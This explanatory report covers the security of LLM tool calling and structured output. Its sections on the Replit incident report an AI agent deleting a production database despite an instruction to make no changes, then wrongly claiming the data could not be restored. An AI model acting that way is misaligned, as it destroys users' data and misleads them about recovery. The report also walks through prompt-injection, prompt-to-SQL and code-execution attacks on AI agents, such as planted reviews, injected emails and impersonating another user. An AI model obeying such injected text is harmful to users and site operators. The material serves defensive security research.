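How much enforcement lowers accuracy depends heavily on the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy fell by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.2 for Qwen3 8B, a newer model of about the same size. It fell by 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b, though that measurement was noisy. An early run had put Qwen3's accuracy at an implausible 27.2% because the model's reasoning was running into a length limit. Such differences in models and settings probably explain some of the disagreement between the other studies. Reddy and colleagues used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, while Lee and colleagues used Qwen3 and other more recent models.

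Lee and colleagues also tested four models through their providers' APIs. When the prompt asked for a format, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average. The three newer models improved slightly, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.2 points and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast by 2.5 each. Enforcing JSON did not lower Haiku's or Grok's scores either. On logic puzzles, the required fields seem to have made GPT-5.4 nano and Grok work through the clues more reliably.

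GPT-5.4 nano nevertheless failed badly when the engine enforced a format other than JSON. With XML, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model on enforced JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats. Developers therefore can't assume a model will handle one enforced format well because it handles another.

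All four were smaller, cheaper models, and none of the experiments on reasoning includes the strongest models of late 2026. Singh and colleagues tested larger models, but they gave every model a schema, so their results show how many values were wrong but not whether the schema caused the errors.

### Drafting before formatting

The studies disagree about what causes the loss, but they mostly agree that the remedy is to let the model solve the problem in free text and then produce the JSON. The table compares Reddy and colleagues' drafting method with ordinary constrained decoding, again counting only answers that are both correct and valid. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

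| Model | GSM8K, constrained | GSM8K, draft first | MATH500, constrained | MATH500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2% | 39.0% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4% | 73.9% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6% | 91.3% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Part of the gain comes from generating more text. When Reddy and colleagues limited both methods to 600 tokens in total, the gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500 shrank from 23 points to about 3. The 1-billion-parameter model still gained 9 points at 900 tokens, so length doesn't explain the whole gain. The extra time was modest in their setup, where the 7-billion-parameter model took 1.8 minutes instead of 1.6 for all 500 problems.

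The second step can also introduce errors. When the draft was right, the final JSON was right only 73 to 84% of the time, depending on the model. The second step almost never corrected a wrong draft. A shop that used this method for refunds would still have to check the amount in the JSON, because the conversion might change a correct amount.

Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit when a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call. This significantly improved results over writing the structured answer directly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in only two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer improved results in 43 combinations but worsened them in 11. Lee and colleagues suggest that formats harm answers by changing how much the model writes. About 71% of the structured answers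 were shorter than the free ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most.

Drafting probably adds little for a simple refund, because the model only has to copy the amount from the order record. It would matter more if the model had to work out a partial refund from several discounts, but the shop's code can do that arithmetic more reliably.

### Declining to call a tool

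Lee and colleagues excluded tool calls from their conclusions, but *Repair, Not Improvement*, by a different Lee, tested them. Sometimes the right output is no tool call, as when a customer only asks about opening hours. The tests used 200 requests, each in two versions. One version offered ten tools including the right one, and the other offered ten unsuitable tools, so the right answer was "None".

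Three small Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean under three conditions. In the first, they could write freely for up to 256 tokens. In the second, they had to stop after one line. In the third, they had to stop after one line and a grammar limited their answer to one of the ten names or "None". The grammar always allowed the models to decline, so any drop in declining came from the models' choices. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first condition to the third, in percentage points.

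| Model | Language | Correctly declining | Choosing the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The grammar made the models better at picking a tool but, in most cases, worse at declining to use one. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in English, the grammar lowers overall accuracy when more than about 30% of requests need no tool. An unnecessary refund also costs the shop more than a missed one, because a customer who gets no refund can ask again.

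For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered correct declining by 20.0 points and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5, so a test without the one-line condition would have found almost no effect. In English, the one-line limit alone accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points that the largest model gained at choosing tools. Part of that gain may reflect the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if it named two tools, and a longer explanation can easily name two.

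Lee then examined 698 cases in which the grammar turned a wrong answer into a correct "None". In 545 of them, the original one-line answer contained no readable choice. None of the 698 original answers was a correct "None" that a scoring rule had marked wrong. Lee concludes that the grammar repairs unreadable output but does not improve the model's judgement about when to act. The evidence covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters on one inference engine, and larger models may decline more reliably. The prompts for the "None" cases also included two examples answered "None", which probably made declining easier than it would be in a real product.

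A developer can test for this by including requests that need no tool and counting unnecessary calls separately from wrong choices of tool. With the refund assistant, the shop's code can reject a refund for an item the customer never bought, but it can't detect that a customer who did buy the item was only asking how long the guarantee lasts.

These experiments all used schemas written in good faith. A hostile schema can get a model to produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce, so a product that accepts schemas from outsiders has to check both the schemas and the model's output.

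## Faults found in deployed software

Experiments show how often models produce wrong values, but not whether real products check for them. Evidence of that comes from scans of source code, published security flaws and a few failures that companies had to explain in public.

### Calls with no enforced format

A team in Montreal has twice scanned open-source projects for what it calls *LLM code smells*, coding habits that make software built on a model less reliable but aren't necessarily bugs. One of them, "No Structured Output", is a model call whose output the program parses, indexes or runs as if it had a fixed structure, although nothing enforces one. It was the most widespread of the five smells that *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) searched for. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) repeated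 the search on a larger set of projects.

| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects scanned | 200 | 692 |
| Projects with at least one such call | 81 (40.5%) | 302 (43.6%) |
| Correct alerts, among those checked by hand | 16 of 20 (80%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Real cases that the detector found | unknown | 26 of 34 (76%) |

In the hand-checked files of the second study, the detector raised 30 alerts, but there were 34 real cases, so its overall count of such calls is probably a little low. Because it reads one file at a time, it flags calls that are validated in another file and can miss calls inside a helper function. The second scan does not independently confirm the first, because the same team used an extended version of the same tool and both samples include 100 projects from an earlier study.

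The percentages cover all projects that use a model, including any that only show its text to a person and need no schema. The share among projects that parse the output must be higher, but neither study reports it. A flagged call may still do no harm if the program stops when parsing fails. Fixing the flagged calls would also mean changing fairly few files, since those in the second study were in 1,524 of 171,194 files.

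A project with no alerts can still be unsafe, because the detector does not look for missing checks on the values themselves.

### An `eval` in the inference engine

A fault in the engine that runs a model can affect an application even if its developer made no mistakes. When vLLM doesn't constrain the format of the model's output, a parser has to find the tool call in the text, and the operator chooses a parser that suits the model. The parser for Qwen3-Coder, a family of open-weight programming models, contained a flaw publicly listed as CVE-2025-9141.

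The parser receives each argument as text and converts it to the type in the tool's schema, so that `40.00` becomes a number. If it did not recognise the type, it passed the text to `eval`, which runs a string as a Python expression. `eval` turns the text `[1, 2]` into a list, but it will also run an expression that reads passwords or deletes files. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), any logged-in user who could get the model to put code into an argument could run that code on the server. This worked only if the operator had switched on tool calling with this parser and the argument's type was undefined or unrecognised.

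Suppose the shop runs Qwen3-Coder on a vulnerable version of vLLM, and its refund tool has a `details` field whose type the parser doesn't recognise. A customer puts a Python expression in a complaint and persuades the model to copy it into that field. The parser runs the expression with `eval` while assembling the tool call, before the shop's code receives anything to validate. It doesn't use `eval` on the amount or the order number, because it recognises their types.

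Anyone with direct access to vLLM can exploit the flaw more easily. Each request includes its own tool definitions, so an attacker can define a tool with an unrecognised type and then ask the model to call it, as Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* page explains. The risk was therefore probably greatest on servers shared by many people.

The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. On its *CVE-2025-9141* page, Red Hat rates it important but not critical, because the attacker needs a valid login, and says that none of its products were affected.

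vLLM's maintainers fixed the flaw quickly. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting vllm package* (2025) credits Levi Gross with the discovery. An entry in the bug tracker of Red Hat (2025), probably about the same flaw, dates from 19 August 2025. According to Wiz, the maintainers released version 0.10.1.1, without the `eval`, on 20 August, the day the flaw became public. The project had added the parser in July, so the faulty code was in use for about a month, and longer on servers whose operators did not upgrade.

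Wiz also reports that an automated reviewer had flagged the `eval` as a critical vulnerability before the project accepted the parser, and that someone overrode the warning. This detail is less certain than the rest because Wiz's page is AI-generated. If it is true, the automated review caught the fault, but its findings were not binding.

Another vLLM parser had a different fault that year. GitLab (2025) describes a complicated, nested regular expression that the parser used to detect tool calls. Certain texts make such an expression try an enormous number of possible matches, so an attacker could slow the service or make it unavailable. The attack runs no hostile code, but a shop that relied on the engine would lose its assistant while the service was down.

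### LangChain and LLMSmith

The best-known flaws in 2023 were in components designed to run model output, whereas the vLLM parser ran it by mistake. Language models of the time were bad at arithmetic, so LangChain offered a component that had the model write code for a calculation, ran the code and returned the result. Other LangChain components did the same for questions about spreadsheets and data tables. If a user asked the model for a different program, the component would run that too.

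The flaw in the arithmetic component, LLMMathChain, became CVE-2023-29374. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists four more LangChain functions that ran the model's code without checking it, each with a severity score of 9.8. The vLLM flaw scores 8.8 because the attacker needs an ordinary account. Under the standard formula, a flaw with otherwise the same ratings scores 9.8 if no account is needed.

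Liu and colleagues found such flaws with LLMSmith, a tool that reads a framework's source code and traces chains of calls from the functions developers use to dangerous ones such as `exec` and `eval`. The researchers then tested whether a prompt could get hostile code through each chain. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, 19 of which allowed an attacker to run code remotely. The frameworks' developers had confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 had received CVE numbers.

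The researchers also tested 51 public applications that seemed likely to contain these flaws, and attacked 17 successfully. They could take control of the server in 14 of those and become its administrator in 4. These figures don't show what share of all applications were vulnerable, because the researchers had picked likely targets. The failed attacks are also weak evidence of security, since 13 of the other 34 applications were malfunctioning and 10 could not run code. Two were safe because they ran the model's code in the user's own browser, where an attacker could harm only themselves.

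Fixes did not always work. LlamaIndex fixed a flaw in its component for querying data tables, but Liu and colleagues got around the fix through a third-party library. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* examined LangChain 0.1.16, released after the 2023 flaws became public. LangChain's Python tool still ran the model's code. A function with "sanitize" in its name removed only spaces, backticks and the word "python" from the beginning of the code, which cleans up the formatting but does not stop an attack.

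It is debatable whether such a component is faulty, since its purpose is to run code. LangChain's maintainers could not know which developers would offer it to strangers. But the developers were using a function with a name like `create_csv_agent`, which suggests reading a spreadsheet and doesn't indicate that a visitor could take over the server. The maintainers could have required developers to set up some isolation or explicitly accept the risk before the component would start. A similar disagreement later arose over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

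### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

The same mistake recurred in Langroid, a smaller framework. Liu and colleagues had already found that its agent for querying tables ran unchecked code, and in 2025 another Langroid agent received its own advisory, CVE-2025-46725. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* that this agent had the model fill in a query plan that included a field for a calculation. The framework passed that field to `pandas.eval()`, which computes expressions on tables, and an attacker could use it to run commands on the host. As with SQL injection, a schema that only required a string would not have stopped this.

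Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and looked for those that an attacker could exploit only through a model. Five security researchers read the descriptions, the demonstration attacks and the patches, and found 41. They left out cases with too little evidence, so the true number may be higher.

| What happened to the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
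|---|---|
| The software ran it as code or evaluated it as an expression | 20 |
| The software ran it as a database query | 7 |
| It chose a tool or supplied the arguments for a privileged action | 7 |
| The software displayed it as active web content | 4 |
| A parser or dispatcher handled it unsafely | 3 |

The vLLM flaw is among the last three. Only 1.4% of the vulnerabilities needed a model, but just over half of those were critical, which is unsurprising because many of them let an attacker run code. Most of the other vulnerabilities were ordinary software faults, such as careless handling of file paths.

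Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) found a larger share in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*. They collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software, and classified a random 100 of them using OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. Twelve involved "improper output handling", the unsafe use of model output without validation. The shares differ mainly because Shifat and colleagues sampled only advisories of this kind, and could apply the label even if an attacker could also exploit the flaw without going through model output.

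Ten of those twelve advisories also involved prompt injection, and in eight the model had too much authority. Typically, an attacker's text influences the arguments of a tool call, and a program runs them unchecked as a command. A check at any of these steps could have stopped the attack.

Shifat and colleagues found no new kinds of programming error in the advisories, which describe familiar faults such as code injection and command injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian reach a similar conclusion about web applications, where the model usually gives the attacker a way to reach a familiar kind of flaw rather than creating a new one. They describe an attack on DeepSeek's web chat in which the prompt contained an encoded string and an instruction to decode it. The decoded text was HTML containing a script. The chat page displayed the reply as live content, so the script could read the user's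 login token. Web developers have long prevented this kind of attack by converting special characters before displaying text they didn't write.

Familiar faults can still be hard to repair in software that acts on model output. Ma and colleagues asked 20 combinations of coding agent and model to repair both conventional vulnerabilities and ones that need a model to occur. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, which newer models have since replaced. The success rate was about 11 percentage points lower for the vulnerabilities that need a model. On average, 72% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. For example, a patch can easily secure a component that runs model-written code by stopping it from running code, but the component then no longer does its job.

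### What advisories leave out

None of these sources gives a failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many tool calls the affected software handled and how many went wrong, and nobody publishes either number. The count of flaws also depends on how hard people look. Ma and colleagues chose components from a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, so the open-source projects in it get more scrutiny than most.

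Counting the reports takes work. Ma and colleagues collected 3,790 records from three databases and had 2,888 vulnerabilities left after removing duplicates. No standard field records whether a model was involved, so both teams had to read advisories by hand. A record's date can also be misleading. OSV's entry for the vLLM flaw is from July 2026, eleven months after the fix.

Closed-source products are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues successfully attacked 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they could read, but only 3 of the 27 whose code they couldn't. Some of the closed applications may have been safer, but the researchers also had less information to work with when attacking them and had chosen them less precisely. A company that fixes a flaw in its own website also has less reason to announce it, because customers don't need to install anything.

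Severity scores measure what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has done it. Wiz reports no evidence that anybody used the vLLM flaw in a real attack. Advisories also make validation look less effective than it is, because they leave out the checks that work. If the shop's code refuses to refund order 2077, the only evidence is a line in the shop's own log.

Security advisories cover flaws that an attacker can exploit, so an error that refunds 400 dollars instead of 40, with no attacker involved, would not get a CVE number however often it happened. Such errors become public only if someone affected decides to talk about them.

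### A valid command that deleted a production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, reported in a series of posts on X that an AI agent had deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions, and had already told the agent to make no further changes. After the deletion, the agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried a rollback and recovered it.

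Nobody had attacked the system, and the database executed the command correctly. Schema validation would not have helped, because the command was well formed. Lemkin's instruction to stop was only text in the model's input and did not change the agent's access to the database. The system lacked a permission check. An agent that is still developing an application should work on a copy of the data, with credentials that can't delete the original, or should need a person's approval for destructive commands.

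Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted fault, calling the deletion unacceptable and saying it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He did not blame Lemkin's instructions or the company that had trained the model. Replit was in a good position to fix the problem because it supplied the agent, hosted the database and decided what the agent could access. In the shop's case, three different companies might have those roles, and each could blame the others.

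### Where the faults lay

The table sorts the main cases by where the fault occurred. They include a chatbot that gave out other customers' details to anyone who guessed an order number.

| Location | Case | Missing check | Who could add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser, 2025 | Reading arguments as data, never as code | vLLM's maintainers |
| Engine | vLLM's parser with the nested regular expression, 2025 | A pattern that can't take extreme time to match | vLLM's maintainers |
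| Framework | LangChain's code-running components, 2023 | Isolation, or the developer's explicit consent, before code runs | LangChain's maintainers; the developer could isolate the component |
| Framework | Langroid's query plan, 2025 | A limit on what a calculation may contain | Langroid's maintainers |
| Application | DeepSeek's web chat | Converting special characters before display | DeepSeek |
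| Application | The chatbot's order lookup | Comparing the order's owner with the person asking | The chatbot's operator |
| Permissions | Replit's agent, 2025 | Separate databases for development and production | Replit |

An application developer could do little about the two engine faults except install the new version, and until August 2025 few would have had reason to suspect the Qwen3-Coder parser. By contrast, no update to an engine or framework could have fixed the order lookup.

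## Tests of sandboxes and other limits on execution

Separate databases would have stopped Replit's agent regardless of what it wrote. Such limits restrict what a model's output can do, so they work even when the model is mistaken or an attacker is steering it. But each limit controls something different, and several would still let the shop pay the wrong refund.

### What each limit controls

Suppose some refunds involve several discounts, and the shop lets the model write a short Python script to work out the amount. The weakest way to isolate the script is a *restricted process*, in which the operating system runs the script like any other program but denies it most files and system functions. A *container* gives the script its own view of files, processes and the network, but the script still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so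 a flaw in the kernel can let the script escape the container. A *micro virtual machine*, or microVM, has its own kernel, and the processor keeps it separate from the host machine.

Strong isolation can add little delay. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs a whole agent in a microVM and passes its file operations and network requests through a monitor outside the microVM. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes.

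A *network allow-list* names the servers that the script may contact, and a firewall or proxy outside the sandbox blocks all others, so the script can't send customers' addresses to an attacker's server. A *read-only role* is a database account that can query tables but not change them, and *row-level permissions* restrict the account to certain rows. With a *spending cap*, the code that holds the payment key rejects any refund above a set amount or total. *Human approval* pauses the action until a staff member approves it.

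The table shows which of these limits would stop two of the shop's bad refunds. It assumes that order 2077 also contains a $40 item.

| Limit | Setting at the shop | 400.00 for 40.00 | Order 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process, container or microVM | The script can't reach other files or the payment key | No | No |
| Network allow-list | The system can contact only the payment service | No | No |
| Read-only role | The model's queries can't change the order table | No | No |
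| Row-level permissions | Queries return only the logged-in customer's orders | No | Yes, if the payment code finds the charge this way |
| Spending cap | 50 dollars per automatic refund | Yes | No |
| Human approval | Staff see the request next to the order record | Yes, if they compare the two | Yes, if they compare the two |

The first three limits do not stop either refund, because both are correctly formatted requests to a permitted service, and a sandbox cannot check whether a refund is correct. The sandbox also does not control what happens to its output. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) raises the problem of trusted programs outside a sandbox that read what the agent produces inside it. If the isolated script writes 400.00 to a results file and the shop's payment program reads that file, the shop pays 400 dollars even though nothing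 has escaped the sandbox.

A cap limits the loss, but refunds within it can still be wrong. If the shop also limits automatic refunds to a total of 1,000 dollars a day, an attacker can use up that amount with 20 refunds of 50 dollars, and honest customers then get no automatic refunds until the next day. A separate cap for each customer helps if the attacker can't easily open more accounts.

A reviewer asked to approve a request has no reason to object if the screen shows only the model's summary, such as "damaged item, 400 dollars". The shop's code has to fetch the price and the owner of the order from the database and display them next to the request.

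### Queries that the model writes

Parameterised queries protect the shop only when a developer writes the SQL. If customers can ask open questions, such as which of their orders are late, the model may write the whole query. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues explain in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* that ordinary SQL sanitising tools can't flag these injections either, because they look for suspicious values inserted into a template.

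The shop can parse the query instead. A parser breaks the text into a tree of clauses, tables and functions, and the shop's code compares that tree with allow-lists. The code might accept only a single SELECT statement limited to the orders and products tables and a few harmless functions. Searching the text for words such as DELETE is less reliable, because it would reject an innocent search for reviews containing the word "delete" and miss a SELECT statement that calls a function which deletes rows. Text filters for shell commands have the same problem. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the filters in all but one of the surveyed agents could interpret a command differently from the shell that ran it.

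The parser, like a grammar, would still accept `SELECT * FROM orders`, but row-level permissions limit which rows it returns. After login, the shop's code sets the session's customer to 381, and the database restricts every query on the table to that customer's rows. A query for order 2077, which belongs to another customer, returns nothing. If the payment code has to look up the card charge through the same database role, it finds no charge to refund.

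The parser and the database role depend on each other. In the PostgreSQL database, a row-level rule can read the customer's number from a session setting, but a SELECT statement can change that setting by calling the function `set_config`. If the parser permits that function, the model can switch to another customer's number and read that customer's orders. Conversely, a destructive statement that gets past the parser's allow-list still fails if the account has no right to change the table.

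A framework can produce a similar effect by rewriting the query. Pedro and colleagues built an extension to LangChain that replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a subquery limited to the current user. A query for every customer's email address, `SELECT email FROM customers`, would become:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 381) AS own_rows`

Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average, and checking the query's type took 0.7 milliseconds. Rewriting suits a developer who can't change the database's permissions, but it protects the data only if the rewriting program recognises every mention of the table that the database does. Pedro and colleagues discussed database roles but did not test them, because they wanted defences that a framework could supply.

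### Prompt-to-SQL attacks since 2023

The study first appeared as *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), when developers were starting to connect chatbots to databases through LangChain. The researchers built a small job site whose chatbot could read and change everything in two tables, one of users and one of job postings. They ran each attack 20 times with GPT-3.5 on LangChain's *chain*, which runs one query per question, and its *agent*, which can run several.

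| Attack | Success, chain | Success, agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table or change records, with no rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Read the whole users table, with no rule in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Rewriting; preloading |
| Change data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Rewriting; preloading |
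| Make the chatbot deny that there are any jobs, through text in a job posting | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Change a user's email address, through text in a job posting | Not possible | 100% | Query checking; guard model |

*Preloading* means copying the user's data into the prompt so the model can answer without running a query. The *guard model* is a second language model that checks query results for hidden instructions before the first model reads them.

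Rules in the prompt were easy to defeat. The researchers told the model to return only the current user's data, then got around this rule by claiming to be user 2. Query rewriting stops that attack because the user's number comes from the application, not from the conversation.

No check on queries could stop the false answer about jobs, because the chatbot runs a legitimate query, reads the attacker's sentence in the result and repeats it. Only the guard model caught this attack. It detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But the researchers had generated many of the malicious prompts by rewording known attacks.

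The team also hired two security analysts, who spent up to three hours on each of five open-source applications. Nearly every applicable attack worked. The main exceptions were due to how the applications were built. One application's code blocked all changes to the database, and another ran exactly one query per question, so an instruction hidden in the results could not trigger a second query.

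A later article, *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), lists vulnerabilities of this type in widely used frameworks, including cases where attackers got past tools that were supposed to be read-only. According to the article, public reports of a customer database lost to such an attack remain rare, partly because of limited disclosure.

The models in the original study are now very old. In 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models. Simple prompts such as "Ignore previous instructions" no longer worked reliably, but more persuasive prompts worked on several of the models.

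### One application, seven models

In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's mock ticket site, TicketOracle, the assistant has one tool, which fetches a web address supplied by the model. The site's code accepts any address. An administrative service on the same server can list and delete users. It answers only requests from that server, so the assistant can reach it but an outsider can't.

In four direct attacks, the attacker asks the assistant to test whether a port is open, list the users, delete a record, or make a deletion that returns an empty reply. The fifth attack uses the planted review, which the assistant reads when an innocent user asks about the event. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials. The strict prompt lists the permitted addresses.

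| Model | Test a port | List users | Delete | Delete, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
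| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row tested the same application. The four direct attacks succeeded 40 times out of 40 with one model and never with two others. The flaw is in the architecture, because the code fetches whatever address it receives. The choice of model determines how often an attacker can exploit that flaw. A developer who tested the site only with GPT-5.2 might conclude that it was safe and later switch to a cheaper model.

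The seriousness of a request also doesn't determine whether a model refuses it. GPT-oss never revealed the list of users but deleted a record every time. It then refused all ten deletions that returned an empty reply, although these did the same damage.

Ten trials can't establish that a model is safe, because a model that obeys one attack in 20 would pass ten independent trials about 60% of the time. These trials also weren't independent, since all ten took place in one conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the conversation went on. For every attack except the empty-reply one, the researchers counted a success only if the assistant both fetched the address and repeated what it found, so the table may omit some forbidden requests whose results the assistant didn't repeat.

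The strict prompt stopped every direct attack, but a model can still disregard it, as Llama did when it read the planted review. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event identifier, from which the site's code builds the address. They also recommend that the code reject redirects and internal addresses, and that the network block connections to internal services by default. They did not test these measures, but if the code works as intended, every model in the table would score zero because none could name the administrative service as a destination.

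### Letting only trusted text decide the actions

An allow-list works less well when the attacker's destination is also legitimate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can leak sensitive data through a plausible message. To stop this, the system has to track where the recipient and the data came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. A *privileged model* reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program that makes all the tool calls. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text, such as emails, but has no tools and can only return values to the program.

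Suppose a member of the shop's staff types, "Refund the item that the customer on order 1042 reports as broken." The privileged model might write:

```
email  = latest_email(order="1042")
item   = quarantined_model("Which item is broken?", email)
amount = price(order="1042", item=item)
refund(order="1042", amount=amount)
```

The email may also contain an instruction to refund order 2077. The privileged model never reads the email, so the program has no second refund. An interpreter runs the program and records the origin of each value. It marks `item` as coming from the email and `amount` as depending on `item`. Before each tool call, it applies the shop's policies, such as requiring the order number to come from the staff member's request.

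The email can still influence the result. An attacker can get the quarantined model to return the name of the most expensive item on order 1042, and the program will refund that item's price. A policy could block any refund whose amount depends on an email, but it would also block the honest ones. The shop would probably send such cases to a person.

### What origin tracking costs in usefulness

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel applications. In the attacked versions, some of the text the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. Hempel and colleagues tested several defences against 629 attacks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

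| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL, with policies | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

In Progent, a language model reads the task and derives rules for which tool calls to allow. CaMeL stopped all but about one attack, yet it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues had an interest in the comparison because they developed Kairos, but other teams have found similar drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another rival design, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while its own system completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policies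 halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

Much of the loss of usefulness comes from refusing actions whose values come from untrusted sources. Many ordinary tasks need such values. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, for instance, the account number comes from the bill. Kairos itself completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks when Hempel and colleagues made it refuse everything its policy couldn't approve, and this strictness brought no measurable gain in security.

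More precise tracking recovers some of the loss in completed tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a policy from FIDES, a design that spreads labels for trust and secrecy through the agent's whole flow of information. It completed 62.5% under a policy that applied rules to the individual arguments of each action, and 83.7% with the benchmark's built-in defence.

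*Data Flow Control* (2026) similarly argues that, for databases, coarse restrictions on tools block safe actions because they don't follow the data. It proposes rules about which rows a result may derive from. For the shop, such a rule could require the refund amount to come from the price recorded for order 1042. That rule would catch a refund of 400.00, which no sandbox can do.

### Holding an action until its effects are clearer

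Kairos stays useful by postponing some decisions. Its policy approves an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and the data is allowed to go to its destination. It refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids. The monitor holds all other actions while the agent continues as if they had happened. File changes go to a temporary copy, and outgoing requests wait at the proxy. Before a held action becomes irreversible, a reviewer looks at what the agent did next and decides whether to allow it. The reviewer can be a person, but in the tests it was a second language model.

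Holding an agent's action for later review helps when the first step of an attack looks harmless. In one example, a setup guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the user saves a new version of the code, as many legitimate guides do. The monitor holds the change. When the agent saves a version, the script tries to send out a private key, which gives the reviewer grounds to discard the script. Holding is less useful for a refund. The monitor could hold the payment request until the agent finished its task, but the agent's later steps might not reveal that the amount was wrong.

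The reviewer also reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to persuade it. Hempel and colleagues tested an attacker that used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases with the defence and 52.4% without one. The successes against the defence involved tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. A shop employee who tells an agent to "do whatever the customer asks in this email" gives an attacker the same opportunity.

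The scores measure the quality of the policy's and the reviewer's decisions. They provide little evidence about the microVM, because AgentDojo's tools are simulated and the researchers connected the monitor to them through an adapter. Confinement depends on the design, and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent can't break out of the virtual machine.

### Longer tasks, several agents and stronger models

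CaMeL's privileged model has to plan before it sees any data, which is hard when each step depends on what the last one revealed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans had to anticipate what might appear, so they averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

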